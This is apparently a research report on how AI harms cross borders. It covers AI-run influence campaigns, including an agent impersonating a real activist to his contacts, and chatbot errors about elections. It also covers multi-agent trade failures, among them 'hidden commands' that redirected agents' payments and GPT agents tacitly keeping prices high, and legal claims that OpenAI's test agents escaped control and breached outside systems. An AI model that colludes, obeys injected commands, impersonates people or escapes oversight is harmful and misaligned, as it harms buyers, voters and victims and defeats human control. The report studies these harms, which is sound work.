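| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented |
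| The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of sites to influence AI models | The copying is documented; the purpose is an inference from the sites' design and low human traffic |
| One operator could run thousands of AI personas | Forecast |
| Agents could test millions of small variations and spread the most successful | Forecast |
| False agreement between accounts could change what voters believe | Forecast, and dependent on how platforms rank and moderate posts |
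| Doubts spread about election authorities could make it acceptable to postpone a vote | Forecast, and the most speculative |

The forecasts are plausible because each part of such a system already exists. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, concludes that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. It distinguishes these swarms from networks of false personas that people still largely direct, and most known campaigns seem to be the simpler kind.

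The best historical comparison, a large Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, gives some reason for doubt. The agency employed people to pose as Americans. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. That may be true, but an agent that posts a hundred times as much could still reach mostly the same 1% of users.

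### Nine campaigns that used Claude

The Anthropic report that describes the 2026 hacking cases also covers nine influence operations. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content spreads. Category One, the lowest, means the content stayed in one community on one platform.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Audience | Scale | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
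| A Russian state-aligned operator | Central African Republic | Daily content for a radio station | Four |
| A French advertising company | Six continents, with a focus on the US, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo | About 70 fake news sites, at least 8,913 articles and over 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| A technology company in Istanbul | Malaysia | About 1,000 false accounts | Two |
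| People working for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global audience | Articles and broadcast scripts from four Claude accounts | No rating |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Iran and abroad | Paid campaigns on over 100 channels | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Messages to individuals, networks of Instagram accounts and broadcasts | Two |
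| One operator, probably in Kenya | Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | The UN, European politicians and people following the war in Sudan | About 300 false accounts | Three |

The Bangladeshi and Kenyan campaigns were apparently domestic. The others reached foreign audiences or tried to, though only some of them concerned an election.

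The Malaysian case is the clearest attempt to build a tool for manipulating a foreign election. The Turkish company combined census and electoral data on all 222 parliamentary constituencies with a control panel for its false accounts. The software "warmed up" each account to look real before use, and operators could set how many artificial views a politician would receive. One request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread among real Malaysians.

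In Moldova, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles for Russian state media, and also spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Several outlets repeated the same stories, which made the stories look independently confirmed. One Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views. Whether such a campaign breaks the international ban on coercive intervention is a separate legal question.

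The cases vary widely in how much the AI acted like an agent. The Kenyan operator supplied the opinions and used Claude to turn them into posts, as in the text-generator example. The operators of the Iranian opposition network shared an agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing each session. They also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved.

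That impersonation may be the most worrying technique in the report, because people are more likely to answer a friend than a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only conversations between strangers, and they note that existing relationships can make political messages unusually effective. An account impersonating a friend would therefore have an advantage that their experiments did not measure.

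Most of the content in Anthropic's nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through radio and television stations that already had audiences. This is consistent with the experiments because AI makes political text nearly free to produce, but the operator still has to get someone to read or hear it.

Low engagement does not prove that these methods fail, however. Anthropic shut down several operations before they had built an audience, and it cannot directly observe an operation once the content leaves Claude. The Breakout Scale also measures how far content spreads, not whether people believe it. Anthropic reports no measured effect on votes in any of the nine cases.

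### Wrong answers without bad intentions

A chatbot can affect a foreign election even if nobody intends it to. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots routine questions about voting in ten American states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 29% of the English answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. About 12% were outdated or wrong enough to seriously mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

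The models gave accurate and complete answers 55% of the time in Spanish and 71% of the time in English. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model tested, relied on information from past elections in 20% of its English answers. If an American missed a deadline because of one of those answers, that would be a small cross-border harm under the broad definition that includes advice from foreign models.

These figures probably overstate the average error rate. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developers' APIs, whose answers may differ from those in the public apps. The test also involved chatbots rather than agents. An agent requesting a postal ballot for someone could act on the same wrong deadline before that person had seen it, causing them to miss the vote.

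US chatbots make similar mistakes abroad. Before the 2026 Scottish election, the British think tank Demos tested five services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found factual errors in about a third of the answers. Local Government Lawyer reports that the errors included a wrong election date, false advice about whether voters needed identification, an invented candidate and two invented scandals. The invented scandals are probably harder to correct, because a voter can look up the election date on an official site but may not think to check whether a scandal happened.

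Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. A study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study's four chatbots overlapped with those in the June test, so the higher figure may mainly reflect different questions and marking.

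Outside testing can lead to improvements. The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research on the 2024 state elections substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. A small country with its own language may have nobody to do such testing.

The chatbots did better against deliberate falsehoods. In the June test, none of the six endorsed a misleading claim about American elections more than 4% of the time. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. This suggests that networks such as Pravda do not dominate the main chatbots' answers, although failing one time in four is a lot for a product with millions of users.

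### Few votes, but perhaps less trust

Sceptics have good evidence that such campaigns rarely change election results. The Russian operation of 2016 had no detectable effect, persuasive effects in experiments fade, and most exposed accounts had few real readers. An Alan Turing Institute report on a major election year also found no concrete evidence that AI had changed an outcome, according to Digital Watch's *AI threats to democracy spark concern in new report*.

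That finding can rule out only large effects. A campaign that gained 670 votes out of 10 million would not show up in opinion polls, and it would change the result only if the race was extremely close. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether those votes had decided it.

The Turing report raised more concern about voters' trust, which a foreign campaign might damage without persuading anyone. In a February 2026 survey of about 735 people by the Scottish Election Study (2026), most respondents expected AI-generated fake news to have at least a fair amount of influence on the coming election. People who believe this have a reason to reject a result they dislike. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people suspect that any account could be fake. They also say that real users may be accused of being bots.

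But the survey measured what people expected, not whether they trusted elections less, and it cannot show where the expectation came from. News reports and researchers' warnings may have contributed more than any foreign agent. Damage to trust is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against large changes in votes. A better test would survey the same voters before and after a campaign is exposed, and compare them with voters who had not heard about it.

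## Trade between agents: evidence from test markets and simulations

In a multi-agent trade system, agents working for different firms deal with one another to search, bargain, order, ship or pay. The firms may be in different countries and subject to different laws. An agent that only reads about trade, as OpenAI's agents apparently did on the UN trade statistics site, is not part of such a system. The Canadian wholesaler's agent wasn't either, because conventional software took its order. If the Indian maker had used an agent to quote a price and accept the order, the two agents would have formed a small multi-agent trade system.

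### What firms use and what is on trial

Large companies already let agents bargain for them. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts across thousands of suppliers, and that other firms' software manages purchasing negotiations for Boeing and BP. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), agents are closing such deals at scale. In these examples, an agent negotiates for the buyer, but the supplier's negotiator may well be a person.

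Systems with agents on both sides seem to be rare. The Gradient Institute consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for its August 2026 report to the Australian government, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents to one another. Agents that deal with outsiders mostly have narrow jobs, such as answering customers' questions from a handbook. But a firm can join a multi-agent system without noticing, because the customer its agent is talking to may be another agent.

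Fuller forms of trade between agents are still being tested. In Anthropic's Project Deal, employees' agents traded real personal belongings without a person approving each step. Payment methods are also unsettled. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS describes many competing standards for agents' purchases and doubts that any single one will dominate.

Most evidence about agents trading with one another comes from simulations. The main ones leave out customs offices, exchange rates and national laws, so they can show how trouble arises between firms but not how often it would cross a border.

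### What trade could gain

Suppose a company buys $10,000 of packaging a year from a small foreign supplier. Negotiating could save 2%, or $200, but would take $500 of staff time, so the company doesn't negotiate. An agent that costs $5 makes the negotiation worthwhile, and the supplier may benefit too, for example by getting a longer contract in return for a lower price.

Agents can also find things that a website doesn't show. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) points out that a business may not list every version of its products, and that a person has to spend time on phone calls to ask about them. Two agents could settle such questions with almost no effort. This would probably help small exporters most, since they can't afford sales staff who answer in every language and time zone.

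### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In trade, an exporter's agent and an importer's agent might both aim to keep a shipment of vaccines cold, but each assume that the other has booked refrigerated storage at the port. Gradient Institute recommends that agents exchange structured forms instead of free text. The deal would then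 stop until somebody filled in the field for "who books storage".

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any case in which agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. Exporters' agents could reserve cargo space in the same way, so that ships leave half empty while other firms' goods wait on the quay. In a test that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

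Agents collude when they cooperate at someone else's expense instead of competing as they should. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Those algorithms were simpler than today's agents, but this evidence comes from prices real customers paid, not from simulations. If agents for two coffee exporters stopped undercutting each other, importers abroad would pay higher prices.

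Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating. But they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent may be better at pursuing its own firm's interest.

### A test market with 300 businesses

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which 100 customers and 300 businesses each had an agent. The businesses were restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as parking. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

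The researchers scored each purchase by a simple rule:

customer's gain = value of a complete order − price paid

An order that lacked anything the customer needed had no value. If the items usually cost $20, a complete order was worth $40. An agent that paid $18 for a complete order gained its customer $22, but if the customer needed parking and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the $18.

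When the search tool showed only the best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search, the leading models still did better than a customer who didn't check for parking and bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. This is good evidence that agents can find suitable partners by asking questions.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The drop for GPT-5 might have been smaller if the researchers had not set it to reason as little as possible.

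The agents also chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never took the third, so answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In international trade, a supplier that has a person check every quote could keep losing to one whose agent replies at once, even if the slower supplier's goods were better. Barring agents from accepting any offer before a deadline would probably help.

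Some businesses in the test cheated with invented awards, fake reviews or hidden commands. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the cheating business.

### Agents that bargain

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations and secured 95.4% of the joint profit available.

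The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to reach a deal, while economic theory predicts 1.25 for perfectly rational bargainers. Each extra round in the experiment reduced the value of the deal, and the delay cost 21% to 34% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test. Real agents can exchange offers in seconds, so two more rounds would probably cost little.

The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best models. Another experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), found similar mistakes in older models. Some sellers priced below cost to suit a buyer with little money, and many buyers revealed their budgets despite instructions not to unless strictly necessary. Such errors could badly hurt a small exporter that runs a cheap model, but ordinary software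 that calculates the profit before the agent may accept would catch most loss-making contracts.

A better model doesn't always win a larger share of the profit. When Alibaba's Qwen models bargained with one another, the buyer got 70% of the joint profit on average. The buyer's share was 50% among Google's models and 40% among OpenAI's. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. A supplier could therefore lose money to foreign buyers for years because of an unnoticed tendency in its model. However, the split depended far more on how patient the models were told to be than on which model was used, so a firm that knew about the problem could correct much of it.

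### High prices without an agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The researchers instructed each agent to earn as much as possible in the long run and did not mention cooperation. The agents could not send messages and were not told that their competitor was software.

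Each unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two instructions. The average final price was 1.69 when the instruction mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Prices were even higher when the instruction repeated the importance of profit instead, and some exceeded the monopoly price.

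The agents' notes suggest a reason for their prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so the notes were at least part of the cause.

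In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instruction that stresses profit. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. An importer that would have paid $1.47 million for a year's coffee would pay $1.79 million for the same amount.

Sellers in real markets would often find it harder to keep prices high. The main experiment had only two sellers, no new company could enter, and customers could not bargain. People also avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues cite research in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Agents may do what a clever manager would do, but many firms could buy that behaviour at once, without meeting or even intending to raise prices.

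Agents may also avoid competing with each other. In a simulation reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents divided the markets for several products among themselves. If agents acting for exporters in two countries divided markets by country, each would stay out of the other's home market, and buyers in both countries would have less choice.

### Orders that swing more at each step

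Supply chains have a problem called the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what customers buy become larger and larger changes in orders further up the chain. Business schools teach it with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Deliveries take time, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in a supply chain to agents and compared their results with those of more than 100 students. The best set-up cut the chain's costs by up to 80%, but the agents were erratic. With GPT-5 mini, the average cost over 30 identical games was 3,927 and the worst was 8,644. Taking the model's most common answer out of 100 did not make the orders steadier. Long and colleagues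 conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so more answers repeat the same poor reasoning.

Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested the newer models GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash in a similar supply chain. The variance (a measure of spread) of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and at the far end of the chain it was 13 to 179 times. Much of this came from ordering in bursts. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, then bought a large batch.

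This was a small pilot with only three patterns of customer demand. When Amar repeated the same games, the figure for one supplier went from 8 to 134. The exact numbers are therefore of little use for comparing models, although all three models made orders swing more than demand did. A standard textbook ordering rule also amplified the swings in demand, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the last supplier.

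*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which human players also produced the bullwhip effect, even though its four usual business causes had been removed. One reason was that the players, like language-model agents, failed to count all the goods they had already ordered but not received.

### A 10% rise that becomes 28.6%

Suppose pharmacies in Canada sell 10% more amoxicillin during a bad winter. They buy from a Canadian wholesaler, which buys from a Dutch distributor. The distributor buys from a capsule maker in India, which gets the active ingredient from a Chinese factory. Each company's agent assumes that the rise will continue and adds some safety stock, so it enlarges the change it sees by a factor of 1.3. The Chinese factory then increases production by

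10% × 1.3⁴ = 28.6%

The factory is now making almost three times as much extra ingredient as patients need, even though nothing has malfunctioned and each agent's order is defensible. To do so, it may delay deliveries to customers in other countries. When winter ends and the companies use up their spare stock, orders fall, and the drop grows along the chain just as the increase did.

The table compares two remedies. In the first, the pharmacies share their sales figures with all four companies, so each adds its 30% to the real rise instead of to its customer's order. In the second, no company may increase its orders or production by more than 15%.

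| Company | Increase with no remedy | With shared sales data | With a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wholesaler | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Dutch distributor | 16.9% | 13% | 15% |
| Indian capsule maker | 22.0% | 13% | 15% |
| Chinese factory | 28.6% | 13% | 15% |

Both remedies have some experimental support. In Long and colleagues' games, telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, and a fixed budget for orders cut costs by 3% to 41%. But giving agents figures on stock levels often made the swings worse. Human firms also use these remedies. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment in which sharing stock data reduced people's order swings without eliminating them.

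Each remedy has a drawback. Sales figures are valuable to competitors. A limit applies whether demand rises from panic or real need, so if an epidemic raised sales by 40%, a 15% limit would leave patients without medicine.

### Which failures newer models still show

Newer and stronger models largely no longer make the mistakes that an agent can avoid on its own. The best models in Liang and Xu's study signed no loss-making contracts, and the strongest in the Microsoft market mostly resisted fake awards and reviews. It is less clear whether agents still accept the first offer they receive, because that evidence dates from October 2025.

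Newer models still produce high prices and swelling orders. GPT-5.2 kept prices high two years after GPT-4 did, and the models in Amar's pilot, though small, date from late 2026. This partly supports Hammond and colleagues' warning about collusion. Firms profit from high prices, so there is no reason to expect prices to fall as models get better at earning profit.

In one encouraging result, Amar found that no agent proposed a secret payment or any other forbidden deal involving money. But the agents knew that the rules banned such deals and that the game recorded violations. Fish and colleagues' agents kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a lack of suspicious messages is weak evidence that agents are competing.

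### Can anyone trace the harm to one party?

Some of these harms are easy to trace. If an agent signs a contract that loses money, the records show which agent accepted it and who deployed it. High prices are harder to trace, but an investigator who had both firms' instructions could rerun the agents with different wording, much as Fish and colleagues did, and see whether prices fell. The firms could not simply blame the software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

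The amoxicillin chain is the hardest case. One way to find a cause is to ask what would have happened without each company's contribution. If any one of the four had passed on the change without enlarging it, the Chinese factory's increase would have been 22.0% instead of 28.6%, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Because the difference is the same for all four, this test can't identify one company as the cause. The differences can't be used as shares of the blame either, because they add up to 26.4 points, while the total excess over the real 10% rise is only 18.6.

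Gradient Institute reaches the same conclusion in general terms: some outcomes have "no single point of failure" because the behaviour arises from interactions between agents. Its report groups systems by who governs them. If one company ran all the agents in the chain, it could limit their orders. If the four companies traded on a shared platform, the operator could set limits, share the sales data and keep a common record. On the open internet, nobody can do these things, and each company sees only the orders it receives and sends.

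The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, dated 2 September 2026, proposes standard identities for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents behave together, continuous monitoring and incident reports. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025), by foundation staff members Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, compares agents to ships, which cross jurisdictions safely because they broadcast their identity and position. The comparison works well for finding out who placed an order, but less well for the amoxicillin chain, where all four companies already know whom they trade with and the missing information is what the pharmacies actually sold. The foundation also published Hammond and colleagues' report, so these sources are not independent of one another.

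The memo's suggestions on liability and insurance may suit such cases better, because an insurer can pay for a loss without deciding who was at fault. The four companies could each pay into a fund for customers who don't receive their deliveries when orders surge. They would first have to agree on how much of a shortage came from their agents and how much from the bad winter.

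## Which country can act, and what states owe one another

Australian law covers what an agent does to an Australian server, wherever the agent runs. Making OpenAI obey an Australian court is harder, because the company is based in San Francisco and Australian officials have no powers there.

Jurisdiction consists of the powers to make rules, decide cases and enforce decisions. A state may usually make rules about conduct abroad that causes damage at home, and its courts can often hear the resulting cases. But it normally needs another country's permission to enforce decisions there. Without that permission, its police can't make an arrest in the other country and its bailiffs can't seize a bank account there.

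The classic authority is a 1927 case about a collision on the high seas between the French steamer *Lotus* and a Turkish ship. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), let Turkey prosecute a French officer, who had since arrived in Constantinople. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission.

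A country may not be able to enforce its court orders abroad. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order in *Google v. Equustek* that required Google to remove a seller's websites from search results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

An agent whose actions affect five countries may give each of them a reason to apply its own law, but it doesn't give any of them more power to enforce that law. In practice, a country can make a company pay only if the company has staff or money there, or customers it wants to keep.

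### Suing over the wrong capsules

Suppose the Canadian wholesaler is in Ontario, and the Singapore sourcing company's software changes the strength of the amoxicillin from 250 to 500 milligrams. The wholesaler pays $38,000 for capsules its customers don't want. The Indian maker filled the order as it was written, so the wholesaler would probably blame the sourcing company, or the US developer whose agent failed to detect the change.

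A claim against the developer depends mostly on their contract. Such contracts usually specify a court or arbitrator and the applicable law, and limit damages, sometimes to a few months' fees. Arbitration would make enforcement fairly easy, because all the countries involved have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. But even an enforceable award would be worth little if the contract limits damages to $600.

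The wholesaler has no contract with the sourcing company, so it would have to sue for negligence. An Ontario court would first ask whether the case had a real connection to the province. In *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada listed the usual connections: the defendant lives or does business there, committed the wrong there or made a relevant contract there. A loss in Ontario is not enough by itself, and neither is a website that people in Ontario can open. The court could accept either the sourcing company's argument that it made its mistake in Singapore or the wholesaler's argument that the company knowingly handled an order for a Canadian address.

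The governing law depends partly on which court hears the case. Canadian courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which may be the place where the victim felt the harm. EU courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Singapore's courts normally ask whether the conduct is wrongful under both their own law and the law of the place where it happened. If Ontario law governed, the claim would face another difficulty, because Canadian courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between companies that have no contract with each other.

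If the wholesaler won in Ontario, it would still have to collect the money, and Singapore's courts normally enforce a foreign court's money judgment only if the defendant was present in that country, took part in the case or had agreed to the court's authority. The sourcing company's best defence might therefore be to ignore the Ontario case. Suing in Singapore would avoid that problem, but lawyers in two countries could easily cost more than $38,000. The wholesaler would also need the sourcing company's logs to prove where the strength changed, and an Ontario court can't force a company in Singapore to hand them over.

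The wholesaler would probably be sensible to write off the loss. The law offers it several ways to sue, but its claim is too small to justify any of them. A hospital group with a $20 million loss would have much better prospects.

### The reach of EU law

The EU has gone further than most in writing rules for companies abroad. Article 2 of the AI Act covers developers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". The Act therefore applies to a US company whose agent ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer, even if the agent runs in Texas.

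Running the agent on computers in Ireland probably doesn't bring the wholesaler's order under the Act, because a Canadian company used the result. The same developer would still be covered for the agents it offers to European customers.

The wording also fits requested work better than actions nobody asked for. The Act's preamble refers to output that a company intends to be used in the Union, but nobody intended OpenAI's agents to post on a German wiki. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that its training runs are exempt, and a regulator could reply that a run with access to live websites is a real-world test. For incidents like those of 2026, that argument may matter more than the rule about output.

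Companies that want European customers have a strong reason to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there for many general-purpose models, so regulators have someone to contact. But it does not give injured people a right to compensation.

The EU's revised product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the software is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect or the link.

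For harm from abroad, the directive's most useful provision lets victims claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU when the manufacturer is outside it. For example, a patient in Spain harmed by a Californian company's product would not have to enforce a judgment in California.

In the example of the chatbot that gave a father the wrong interval between doses, the family would have a plausible claim against the firm if both were in the EU. The developer of the base model might also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a claim against the developer could depend on the terms of the model's release.

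Under the directive, only people, not companies, can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It gives no remedy for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. The theft of medical files, one of the most common harms attributed to agents so far, would therefore usually fall outside it, though victims may have a claim under data protection law. Companies have to rely on national rules about fault. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI.

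### Crimes and intent

The Australian inquiry into the Medicare breach was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks they should charge the company. He said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that its officers "need to be held accountable".

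Australia's computer crime laws apply to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, so the main legal obstacle is proving intent rather than distance. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in the same article, gave the example of unauthorised access to restricted data. A prosecutor has to prove intention or knowledge, but an AI agent is not a legal person and legally can have neither. The prosecutor would have to attribute that state of mind to the company, which Hattie expects to be very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did.

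Australian law offers a possible way around this. A court can find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. But the prosecutor must still show that one of the company's employees, officers or agents carried out the act, and the legislators who wrote that rule in the 1990s presumably meant human agents. The "failure to prevent" offence that the government's review suggested would fit much better, because the court would consider whether the company took reasonable steps, but it would almost certainly apply only to future breaches.

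When a person misuses an agent, by contrast, finding that person can be harder for prosecutors than proving intent. The intent of the extortionist who attacked at least 17 organisations was obvious, but nobody has publicly said who or where that person is.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta avoids the problem of intent by arguing that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, removed their safeguards, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped.

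The suit rests on two California laws. One bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety misled the public. The other covers public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean air or a clear road. California has used nuisance law successfully against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to sales of opioid painkillers. Applying nuisance law to unsafe training of AI models would be another new use.

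Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The company also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

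The complaint contains only one side's allegations. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information". If this refers to the Medicare portal, the complaint goes further than the Australian government, which described the information there as non-sensitive.

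California has all three powers over OpenAI. Its legislature can make the rules, its courts can hear the case, and its officials can collect penalties because the company is based in the state. A California order to isolate training runs from the internet would therefore protect Australians better than an Australian judgment that nobody could enforce. But Bonta represents the people of California and can settle the case without asking Australia, and the remedies he seeks don't include compensation for victims abroad.

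Australia could bring its own claim in California, since US courts generally accept suits from foreign governments that the United States recognises. It would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. Its loss would mostly be staff time, so the principle that companies should pay may matter more than the money. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues for that principle in its title, and Bonta's complaint makes the same point about governments, businesses and the public. Two legal commentators doubt that existing law is adequate. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three changes, and *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds the gaps especially serious for model developers.

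### When a company's act becomes a state's

If a victim can't get a remedy from the company, the victim's government might complain to the company's home state, but international law allows this only under certain conditions. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, a state commits a wrongful act when the act is attributable to that state and breaches one of its obligations. The state must then stop the act and make full reparation.

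The rules on attribution come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission finished in 2001, separately from its articles on hazardous activities. The African Union has affirmed that they apply to cyber operations, as CCDCOE records. An act is normally the state's own if it comes from:

- an organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army
- a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private prison company
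- people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control
- people whose conduct the state later adopts as its own.

A private company's agent usually meets none of these conditions. Taxing, licensing or even subsidising a company is not enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ found that the US had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the US lacked effective control of the operations in question.

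The result is different if a government runs the agent. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their instructions, and it would be odd to excuse the state because its defence ministry used software instead of an officer. Dias wrote in Just Security that AI agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state", which is right for a private company's agents but too broad for a defence ministry's.

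### Sovereignty and coercion

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory and government. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines from Albanian waters without permission, even though mines there had recently damaged two British ships. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study by a group of legal experts, a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty by infringing its territorial integrity, or by interfering with or taking over functions that belong to its government, such as collecting taxes.

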